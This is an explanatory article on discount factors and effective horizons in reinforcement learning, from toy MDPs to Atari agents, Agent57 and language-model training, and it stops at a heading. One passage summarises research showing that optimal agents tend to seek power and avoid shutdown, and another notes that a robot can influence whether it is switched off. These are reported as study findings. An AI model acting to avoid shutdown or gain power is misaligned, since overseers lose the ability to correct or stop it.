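# Discount factors and effective horizons in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training

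## Rewards, discounting and the question of farsighted agents

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Game-playing programs and walking robots learn this way, as do chatbots in the later stages of their training. Designers have to decide how much a delayed reward counts. They usually multiply the reward's weight by a number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor and written γ (gamma), once for each step of delay.

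### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot starts in square 3 of a corridor of thirteen squares, numbered from left to right. A delivery at square 1, two moves to the left, earns 1 point. A delivery at square 13, ten moves to the right, earns 2 points. All other moves earn nothing, and either delivery ends the run.

The square the robot stands in is the state, and a move left or right is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every square. Squares 1 and 13 are terminal states, since no reward can follow once the robot enters one. A run from start to end is an episode, after which the robot returns to square 3 and begins again. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that each action leads to each next state, form a Markov decision process (MDP),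 the field's standard mathematical model. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

Some tasks have no natural end. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Such a device could run for years. Other tasks have a fixed deadline, and the best action can then depend on how much time is left. Suppose the robot is in square 5, eight moves from the far end. With eight moves left, it should go right for 2 points. With seven left, it can't reach the far end, so it should go left for 1 point.

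The return is the total reward from a given moment onward. With discounting it becomes

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1},$$

where r_t is the reward for the action at time t. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The value function gives, for each state, the return to expect from following a particular policy from there. Under "always go right" with γ = 0.95, square 12 has a value of 2, because the next move earns the points, while square 3 has a value of 2 × 0.95⁹, or about 1.26. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

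From square 3, the near delivery is worth γ and the far one is worth 2γ⁹. At γ = 0.9, these values are 0.90 and 0.77, so the optimal policy goes left. At γ = 0.95, they are 0.95 and 1.26, so the optimal policy goes right. The optimal direction changes at about γ = 0.917, although the corridor and the points stay the same.

### Why discount at all

One reason to discount is to keep total reward finite. Without discounting, a thermostat that earns a point at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that earns a point at only half the steps, so their totals can't be used to rank them. If γ is below 1 and rewards stay within fixed limits, the sum is finite. A point per step forever then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which people commonly read as the number of steps an agent looks ahead. Discounting also helps a program that improves its value estimates by recomputing each state's value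 from the estimates for the states that follow it. With γ below 1, each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this guarantee of convergence among the mathematical advantages of discounting.

A second reason is that people often want results sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so dawdling slightly reduces the return. The discount factor can represent an interest rate or the chance of surviving another step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that if every step carries a probability of 1−γ that something outside the agent's control ends the run, such as a person shutting down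 a robot, then the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted return. The equality requires that risk to be the same whatever the agent does, and they warn that it may fail where the ending depends on states or actions. A robot that can influence whether somebody switches it off is such a case.

Exponential discounting corresponds to a constant, known risk of not surviving to receive a reward. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that measurements of humans and animals often show a hyperbolic curve instead, which falls more gently at long delays. Exponential discounting is still the standard in reinforcement learning.

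The remaining reason for discounting is to reduce noise in the learner's estimates. Training has to judge an early action by what came after it, and the later a reward comes, the more it depends on other actions and on chance. *Deep reinforcement learning for key distribution based on quantum repeaters* (2022) describes a setting where ordinary discounting did not suit the rewards. There, noise obscures the effect of early actions in long runs, while short runs can end before an action's delayed reward arrives. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces γ as a "forgetting factor" to reduce the variance of estimates that would otherwise add up random terms over a long stretch.

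Some of these reasons are facts about the task, such as an interest rate or a risk of engine failure. Noisy estimates are a fact about the training method, and a designer who lowers γ to reduce noise may care about late rewards as much as early ones. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments that have discounting built in from those where the designer adds it artificially. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that γ is part of the training objective in either case. It adds that γ is not the physical length of a step, so a value of 0.99 can't be converted into a horizon in seconds without knowing how often the agent acts. Discounting is optional in a task that is sure to end, where γ can be 1.

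### How a policy improves

Anyone can solve the corridor by hand. In a video game or a conversation there are far too many states for that, so a neural network represents the policy and training adjusts it from samples. A policy-gradient method lets the current policy act, records what happened, and then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. The expectation usually comes from a critic, a second learned model that predicts the return from each state. Lambert gives the direction of the update as

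$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here θ is the policy network's parameters and J is the expected return. The gradient of the logarithm gives the change in θ that makes action a_t more probable in state s_t. The advantage A_t is how much better the action did than the critic predicted for that state, and it sets the sign and size of the change. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction.

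Suppose that in the corridor γ = 0.95 and the critic currently predicts 1.00 for square 3 and 1.20 for square 4. The robot moves right and earns nothing. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the new square, minus the prediction for the old one: 0 + 0.95 × 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.14. Because this is positive, training makes "right" more probable in square 3, nine moves before any delivery. Training also raises the critic's prediction for square 3. All this depends on the critic having some basis for its prediction of 1.20, which ultimately comes from runs in which the robot happened to reach the far end. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method in this family, also limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy.

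The same terms apply to language models. The text so far is the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and the model is the policy. Reinforcement learning comes late in their training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, with no reward or discount factor. Instruction tuning then continues the same kind of prediction on example answers to questions.

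In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the founding recipe, which used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

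The newest stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning. A program checks the final result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and the model receives a single reward at the end, called an outcome reward. When the Allen Institute for AI used this for its Tülu 3 models in 2024, the stage was a small finishing run on about 10,000 prompts. For DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that made the method famous, it took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert reports that the compute for such training has grown dramatically since. In 2026, several developers train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. Much of this work now aims at agents, which are models that work through many turns. A turn is one output from the model and the environment's response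 to it, such as the result of a search or a program run.

### Why it matters how far ahead an agent looks

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) use a small environment to show how much an agent's best choice depends on how it treats future rewards. The agent chooses once among three paths. The first gives 2 points per step forever after two steps without reward, the second gives 10 per step after five, and the third gives 11 per step after six.

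| How the future counts | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over five steps | **6.0** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 | **11** |

Each criterion picks a different path. An average-reward optimal policy (bottom row) ignores any finite stretch of early reward, so it would choose the third path even if a million steps without reward came first. A discounted agent chooses the third path once γ exceeds 10/11 (about 0.909), so 0.9 is slightly too low. Dewanto and Gallagher recount the general result that every finite MDP has a policy that stays optimal for every γ from some critical value up to 1. "Sufficiently farsighted" can therefore be defined exactly, but the critical value varies between environments.

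Farsightedness matters in the debate about AI risk. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that average-reward optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Shutdown is a terminal state, a single outcome that lasts forever, whereas an agent that stays on can still reach many outcomes, so a reward function chosen without regard to shutdown is more likely to rank one of those highest. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite MDPs. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but did not prove this. Whether they do depends partly on how farsighted real training makes agents, and the answer to that depends on which of four quantities is meant, since all four are called the "horizon".

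Discounting is the most familiar reason an agent acts shortsightedly. The corridor robot with γ = 0.9 could walk to the far end, but it goes left because the larger reward there, once discounted for the delay, is worth less than the smaller one nearby.

Unlike discounting, episode length sets a limit that raising γ cannot remove. Suppose the operators stop every run after eight moves. The far delivery then yields no reward from square 3, and the best policy goes left even at γ = 1, because rewards after the end of an episode do not count for actions within it.

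Farsighted behavior also depends on credit assignment, or how far back from a reward the learning algorithm can change the probability of earlier actions. Suppose the robot has unlimited time and γ = 1, but the algorithm can adjust only the last three moves before a delivery and has no critic to pass value backward. Deliveries at the far end would teach the robot to go right in squares 10, 11 and 12 but nothing about square 3, even though the objective gives distant rewards full weight.

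The last of these is how far ahead the trained model's own goals extend. Its goals here are the outcomes its behaviour steers toward across different situations. If the trained robot is placed in a corridor of a thousand squares, it may walk right until the floor ends, head for the nearest delivery point, or wander once it passes square 13. All of these fit its training equally well, because training never went beyond thirteen squares. The reach of a language model's goals is even harder to determine, because the model starts reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining on human writing, which is full of plans that run for years. Engineers choose the discount factor, the episode length and the method of credit assignment before a run begins, but they can't directly set how far ahead the finished model's goals extend and can only infer it from what the model does.

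## What the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) measures

Of these four limits, only discounting has a standard formula for its size, 1/(1−γ) steps, which researchers usually call the effective horizon. "Discount horizon" is a clearer name, because other research uses "effective horizon" to mean how much search a task requires. The number has two exact meanings, and rewards more than that many steps away still count.

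### Two derivations

Add up the weights that discounting gives to a reward now, one step from now, two steps from now and so on, and call the total S:

$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = 1 + \gamma S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount weights add up to S = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Everything after the first term is the same series multiplied by γ, so S = 1 + γS. At γ = 0.99, the weights on all future steps add up to 100, the same total as 100 steps at full weight. If the reward at each step is at most R_max, the discounted return is at most R_max/(1−γ). Lefebvre and Durand (2025) use this bound in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* to limit how much the values of two states can differ.

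The other derivation treats discounting as equivalent to a constant probability of 1−γ that the run ends after each step. The first step always happens, the second happens with probability γ, and the third with probability γ². Each step that happens adds one to the length of the run, so the expected length is the sum of these probabilities, which is again 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the average run lasts 100 steps, but half the runs end within 69 steps and about one in twenty goes past 300.

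*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* calls the chance of ending at each step the hazard, and interprets discounting as a way to make a policy robust to risks absent from training. A designer who knows the hazard can calculate γ from it. Otherwise the designer has to choose γ, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* objects that this introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ). One alternative it considers is to make the reward weights fall as a power of the agent's age, so that the horizon grows in proportion to that age.

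### Why it is not a cutoff

The weights from step H onward add up to γ^H/(1−γ), which is a share γ^H of the total weight, 1/(1−γ). At H = 1/(1−γ), this share is close to 1/e, or 37 per cent (35 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 36.6 per cent at γ = 0.99). A single reward delayed by that many steps also has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

Descriptions of the rule of thumb tend to understate the weight on rewards beyond the horizon, which is more than a third of the total. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes approximately 100 future steps into account. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) says that the influence of rewards beyond the horizon becomes small. *Hyperbolic Discounting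 and Learning over Multiple Horizons* more safely says that an agent neglects rewards *far* beyond the horizon.

The rule can fail in both directions for the corridor robot. At γ = 0.9, the discount horizon is 10 steps and the far delivery comes on the tenth move, just inside the horizon, but the optimal policy goes left for the near delivery. At γ = 0.8, the horizon is only 5 steps. If the far delivery is also raised from 2 points to 10, it is worth 10 × 0.8⁹, or 1.34, against 0.80 for the near one, so the optimal policy goes right for a reward at twice the horizon.

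The choice between rewards depends on their sizes and on the difference between their delays. If the delays are equal, γ doesn't affect which policy is optimal. For example, when every run takes the same number of steps and gives a reward only at the end, discounting multiplies all returns by the same factor, so the best policy at γ = 0.5 is also the best at γ = 0.999.

### Half-life and truncation error

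For comparing two delays, the half-life is more convenient. It is the delay n at which γⁿ = 1/2, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln\gamma},$$

which is about 0.69 of the discount horizon when γ is near 1. A reward twice as large is worth waiting for if the extra wait is shorter than one half-life. In the original corridor the far delivery pays double and takes eight extra moves. The half-life is 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and 13.5 at γ = 0.95, and it passes 8 at γ = 0.917, which is where the optimal direction changes. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) applies the same arithmetic backward, to how quickly an agent's record of past outcomes fades.

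Someone who wants to ignore everything after H steps needs to know what that could cost. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the part left out is at most

$$\gamma^H R_{\max} + \gamma^{H+1} R_{\max} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

To keep this at or below an error ε, H must satisfy

$$H \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(R_{\max} / (\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the return must be summed over 688 steps, nearly seven times the discount horizon of 100 steps. If one action's return exceeds another's by more than 0.1, ignoring rewards after step 688 can't reverse their order. Stopping at 100 steps could omit up to 36.6 of a maximum possible return of 100.

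Theorists who study very general agents let the user choose how much of the total discount weight may fall beyond the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter define the "ε-effective horizon" as the smallest H with at most a share ε of the weight beyond it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, uses this definition. For exponential discounting, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the horizon as log_γ ε, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, it is 459 steps for ε = 1 per cent. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, and setting it to about 37 per cent gives 1/(1−γ).

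Some authors define the horizon differently. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) sets γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) for a "horizon length" h, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to 199 steps. Under this definition, a window of h equally weighted steps has the same average delay as the discounted weights. Two published horizons can therefore differ by about a factor of two for the same γ.

| γ | Discount horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
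|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 | 5.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 1,533 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 46,050 | 0.90 |

Small changes in γ have large effects when γ is near 1. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the effective horizon by ten and the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away by about 8,500.

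### From steps to seconds

All these horizons count decisions. The horizon in real time is

$$\frac{\text{step duration}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a discount horizon of 10 seconds. At fifty actions a second with the same γ, the horizon falls to 2 seconds. Tallec and colleagues point out that, with γ fixed, the horizon in seconds shrinks toward zero as the steps get shorter, so an agent that acts more often gives less weight to rewards the same number of seconds away.

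To prevent this, they raise γ to a power that matches the change in step length:

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma_{\text{old}}^{\,\delta_{\text{new}}/\delta_{\text{old}}},$$

where δ is the duration of a step. For the faster robot this gives 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, and the half-life stays at 6.9 seconds. They also multiply the reward per step by the step's duration, because otherwise five times as many steps would earn five times as much.

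Holme and colleagues use a simpler rule, γ = 1 − Δt/T_h, where Δt is the time between actions and T_h is the desired horizon. They trained controllers for a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which explosive waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. For the controllers that set fuel pressure separately in each part of the ring, they fixed T_h at 10 time units, in line with the time the chamber takes to refuel after a wave. Training worked better with this rule than with a fixed γ. Δt ranged from 0.25 to 8 units, so γ ranged from 0.975 down to 0.2 with the horizon unchanged.

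The power rule and Holme and colleagues' rule nearly agree for short steps but differ for long ones. When the step grows from 0.25 to 8 units, the power rule raises the discount factor of 0.975 to the 32nd power, which gives 0.44, while Holme and colleagues' rule gives 0.2. The power rule preserves the weight of a reward at a given moment, whereas theirs preserves the discount horizon.

Tallec and colleagues found that deep Q-learning, which learns a separate value for each action, collapsed when steps became very short, even with γ converted correctly. An action that lasts a few milliseconds barely changes the return, so the differences between the actions' values shrink with the step length until the network's errors obscure them.

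Horizons in seconds also depend on the choice of measure. OpenAI (2018) described γ = 0.998 as a half-life of 46 seconds for OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 video game system, which acts about every 0.133 seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same system, divides the step duration by 1−γ, which would give 67 seconds for the same setting.

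### No discounting, and the end of the episode

At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero and the horizon is infinite. In a task with episodes, though, the sum of the weights stops when the episode does. With T steps left, the total weight is

$$1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma < 1), \qquad \text{or } T \text{ when } \gamma = 1.$$

Over a 100-step episode, the discount weights sum to about 63 at γ = 0.99, 95 at γ = 0.999 and 100 at γ = 1. Raising γ from 0.999 to 1 takes the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to infinity but increases the total weight by about 5 per cent.

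The end of an episode cuts off all later rewards, whereas discounting only shrinks them. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the effect with a toy problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can stay in a safe state for 0 points, or jump and earn 1 point but land in a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. If the episode has a fixed length, the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, because the penalties would come after the end. An agent can learn this only if its input includes the time remaining. Otherwise it can't distinguish the last step from earlier ones, and the best it can do is never jump.

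Not every stop in training is the end of a task. Engineers often cut a task that could go on indefinitely into short runs, so that the agent meets more varied situations. Pardo and colleagues argue that the learner should then bootstrap at the timeout, which means using the critic's prediction for the final state in place of the rewards that the run never reached. After a reward r and a move to state s′, the critic's training target is

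$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended at } s' \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout,} \end{cases}$$

where V is the critic's prediction.

Suppose that γ = 0.95 and the operators stop the corridor robot after eight moves to the right, in square 11. If the learner treats the stop as a true end, the target for the last move is 0. If it bootstraps, an accurate critic predicts 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 for square 11, and the target is 0.95 × 1.90, or about 1.8. This target reflects the reward for the far delivery, even though the run stopped before reaching it. But if every run starts in square 3 and stops after eight moves, no run reaches the far end, so the critic has no basis for predicting 1.90 and bootstrapping has no value to pass back. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting runs from varied states for this reason.

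They tested the difference on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. Each move gave a reward of −1, runs stopped after three moves, and γ was 0.99 throughout. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put. The agent that bootstrapped at timeouts learned to head for the more valuable goal from anywhere on the grid. A standard agent with neither feature went for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time, which suited neither version of the task.

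The contrast is larger on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a clock and a 300-step limit, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. With bootstrapping, a robot trained on runs of only 200 steps, or about a second and a half, hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. These experiments used γ = 0.99, which puts 99 per cent of the weight within about four seconds. Hours of steady behaviour are therefore poor evidence of a long discount horizon, since good hopping at each moment depends on little beyond the next few hops.

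In an endless task with steady rewards, γ = 1 is unworkable even with bootstrapping, because the critic would have to predict an infinite total. Even in tasks with real time limits, Pardo and colleagues found that PPO often failed badly at γ = 1 when the agent wasn't told how much time was left. States that looked alike had very different returns depending on the remaining time.

Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, now distinguishes a true end from an outside stop. Its predecessor reported the end of a run with a single "done" signal, and Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* calls it a common error to use that signal to decide when to bootstrap. Versions since 0.26 report "terminated" for a true end and "truncated" for an outside stop, and Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* treats the new target formula as a matter of correctness. A published limit of 1,000 steps therefore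 doesn't show whether later rewards count, because that depends on how the training code handles the stop.

### How much lookahead a task needs

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use the same name for a measure of how hard a task is to learn. They define it through a simple search procedure. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions, and after each sequence finish the run m times with random actions. Take the first action of the sequence with the best average return, then repeat from the next state. If A is the number of available actions, their effective horizon is

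$$H = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big),$$

where m_k is the smallest number of random runs that gives at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. In a task of T steps, the procedure needs T²A^H steps of experience. In the worst case, by contrast, a learner has to try a large share of all A^T possible action sequences.

In the corridor with γ = 1 and no deadline, looking one move ahead is enough to find that going right is better, even though the delivery is ten moves away. Random moves from square 4 reach the far end one time in four, for an average of 1.25 points. From square 2, they reach it one time in twelve, for an average of 1.08. The comparison requires enough random runs to tell the two averages apart.

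Laidlaw and colleagues computed their measure, H, for 155 deterministic tasks taken from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles. They used γ = 1, so the discount horizon was infinite for every task and could not explain why some were harder than others. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 tasks and failed in the other 60. Among the tasks it solved, the bound based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier bound. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵. The results cover only deterministic tasks with a fixed set of actions.

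Lefebvre and Durand compare this measure with the horizon obtained by putting the Blackwell discount factor, the critical value above which the optimal policy no longer changes, into 1/(1−γ). For the corridor as a whole, the critical value is 0.933, which gives a horizon of about 15 steps. It is set by square 2, where the near delivery is one move away and the far one eleven. The two measures can differ greatly, although Lefebvre and Durand write that their idea closely resembles the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues. Consider a task in which exactly one sequence of T actions earns a point and all others earn nothing. Any γ above 0 makes that sequence optimal, so the critical value is 0 and the horizon computed from it is 1 step. The H of Laidlaw and colleagues is close to T, because a learner may have to try nearly every sequence before it finds the one that earns the point.

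## Discount factors used for games, simulated control and robots

Discount factors used in practice are easiest to compare on Atari games, because researchers have tested agents on the same few dozen games under nearly the same rules since 2013. The best-known agents date from 2015 to 2023. Most of the agents are no longer current, but their discount factors remain as defaults in code that people still copy.

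### From steps to seconds on Atari

An Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second. An agent usually picks an action every four frames and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) uses this rate to equate 100,000 steps with 111 minutes of play. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard episode limit as 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes or 27,000 decisions.

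At 15 steps per second, γ = 0.99 has a discount horizon of 100 steps, or 6.7 seconds. At 0.997 the horizon is 333 steps, or 22 seconds, and at 0.9999 it is 10,000 steps, or 11 minutes. At the first move of a 30-minute episode, a reward at the end has about 7 per cent of full weight if γ is 0.9999, but less than 10⁻³⁵ of full weight, which is effectively zero, if γ is 0.997.

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), which started modern deep reinforcement learning by learning many Atari games from raw screen images, used a discount factor of 0.99. So did Rainbow, the 2017 agent in which Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN. They used the same settings for all 57 games, so games of quick reflexes and games of long exploration had the same effective horizon of 6.7 seconds. Episodes were often shorter than 30 minutes because DQN and Rainbow treat the loss of a life as the end of the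 episode in games that give the player several lives.

Later agents used somewhat longer horizons. R2D2, a DeepMind agent whose network carries a memory from step to step, used a discount factor of 0.997. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves, adopted the same value, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The Dreamer agents also learn a model of their environment, and they train their policies on imagined play inside it. DreamerV2 used 0.995 on Atari, a horizon of 13 seconds, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends trying both 0.99 and 0.999 on a new task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists a discount horizon of 333 steps for DreamerV3, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.997. DreamerV3 keeps that setting on every benchmark, from two-dimensional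 video games to three-dimensional worlds and simulated bodies.

Some agents change γ as they learn. BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster*, learns each game from only 111 minutes of play and reuses that data heavily. To prevent overfitting to early experience, it partly resets its network every 40,000 updates. After each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over 10,000 updates, which lengthens the horizon from 2.2 seconds to 22. This schedule gave better scores than a fixed γ.

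The idea came from *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which compared a rising γ with a fixed 0.99 on five games, with five runs of each. With the rising γ, the average score was 64 per cent higher on Q*bert, 18 per cent higher on Enduro and 12 per cent higher on Beam Rider, but 2 per cent lower on Breakout. On Seaquest the average was 6,095, compared with 4,072 for the fixed value, but only two runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored about 2,600, lower than any run with the fixed value. In a longer comparison on six games, raising γ alone helped in only three, while raising it and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, helped in all six.

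*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) points out that Atari games end and their scores are not discounted, so the "true" discount factor γ is 1. Researchers use lower values because agents trained with them often score higher.

### Agent57 and its thirty-two policies

By 2019, R2D2 and MuZero had beaten the human benchmark on 52 and 51 of the 57 games, respectively, but they often learned almost nothing in the rest. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) attributes those failures to the fact that in some games an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it sees any reward, while in others the reward arrives long after the actions that determined it.

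Skiing is their main example of a late reward. The player runs downhill through a series of gates, each missed gate adds five seconds, and the only reward is a penalty at the end in proportion to the total time. On that description, a short discount horizon can favor slower runs. With a penalty of one point per second and γ = 0.997, a 40-second run has a discounted value of −6.6 and a 60-second run −4.0. The slower run has the higher value because its penalty is 50% larger before discounting, but the extra delay reduces it by about 60%. At γ = 0.9999 the values are −37.7 and −54.8, so the faster run has the higher value. MuZero, with γ = 0.997, scored −29,968 on Skiing, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for the human benchmark. This worse-than-random score is consistent with an incentive to ski slowly, though other training problems could also explain it.

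Agent57 trains 32 policies, each with its own discount factor γ and its own weight β on a novelty bonus, an extra reward that the agent generates for reaching unfamiliar situations. One policy ignores novelty and has γ = 0.9999. Six more have values between 0.9999 and 0.997, and the other 25 range from 0.997 down to 0.99 as β rises to its maximum of 0.3. Policies that weight novelty more heavily are given lower discount factors because novelty bonuses arrive at almost every step, so a short horizon can be enough to pursue them, while game points may be rare and far off.

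All 32 policies share two networks, which take the policy's number as an input. One network predicts future game points and the other predicts future novelty bonuses. The value of action a in situation x for policy j is

$$Q_j(x,a) = Q_j^{\text{points}}(x,a) + \beta_j\, Q_j^{\text{novelty}}(x,a),$$

and apart from some random exploration the policy takes the action with the highest value. An earlier agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* had a simpler form of this design. It added one small output layer per discount factor to a shared network, so that each extra horizon cost little computation, and it often beat Rainbow on a random selection of Atari games.

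A bandit algorithm decides which of the 32 policies to play. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the coins between testing machines and playing the best one found so far. Agent57 runs 256 copies of the game at once. At the start of each game, a copy's bandit chooses one policy, and the copy follows it until the game ends. Half of these choices are random. In the other half the bandit picks the policy j with the highest value of

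$$\hat\mu_j + c\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_j}},$$

where μ̂_j is the policy's average score over a window of recent games, N_j is how often the bandit chose it in that window, and c is a constant. The second term favours policies that the bandit has seldom tried. Old games drop out of the window because the policies keep changing as they learn.

This formula uses the undiscounted total score for the whole game. A policy may therefore learn with a horizon of seven seconds but be compared with the others on its score after up to half an hour. Agent57 also drops the older rule that losing a life ends the episode, so rewards in later lives count too.

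Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues measured the effect of choosing γ by giving R2D2 the same kind of bandit over several discount factors, with no novelty bonus. R2D2 then exceeded the human benchmark on 54 games, up from 52, and its median score rose from about 1,460 to 2,360 per cent of the human level. On ten hard games, with each game's score capped at the human level, its average improved by close to 20 percentage points. The gain was smaller for an agent that already had novelty bonuses and separate networks for the two kinds of reward. On Skiing, though, that agent scored −19,818 without the bandit and −4,279 with it.

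A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 made R2D2 very unstable across the full set of games and lowered its final performance. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that this version surpassed the human baseline on Skiing, but the average in their results is −4,596, slightly below the baseline. R2D2 with the bandit scored −3,851 and the complete Agent57 scored −4,203, both above the baseline.

The bandit's choices differed from game to game. On Skiing it soon settled on a high γ, while on Hero it mostly chose a low γ and a large novelty bonus throughout training. On Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and Jamesbond it began with exploratory policies that had short horizons and moved to longer horizons as training went on, much as BBF's schedule does by design.

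Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games. The last game in which it did so was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Its developers attributed the delay to the high discount factor, which lengthens the horizon but makes returns vary more, so the agent needs more data.

### Why board games use γ = 1

MuZero uses a discount factor of 0.997 for Atari games but, like its predecessor AlphaZero, does not discount in Go, chess or shogi. In these board games, both systems receive a reward only at the end: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

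Such a game doesn't need discounting to keep the return finite, because the return always lies between −1 and +1. At γ = 1, the value of a position is also what a player wants to know, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

Discounting would change how the agent plays, because games vary in length. For example, a position might offer a sharp attack that ends the game in 10 moves and wins 80 per cent of the time, or a patient plan that takes 100 moves and wins 95 per cent of the time, with a loss otherwise. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, their average results are 0.6 and 0.9, so the patient plan is better. With γ = 0.99, however, the attack is worth 0.54 and the patient plan 0.33, so the agent would give up 15 percentage points of winning chances to finish sooner. In lost positions it would prolong the game, since a loss 100 moves away counts for much less than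 a loss in 10. At γ = 1, a quick win and a slow one are worth the same.

### Simulated robots and library defaults

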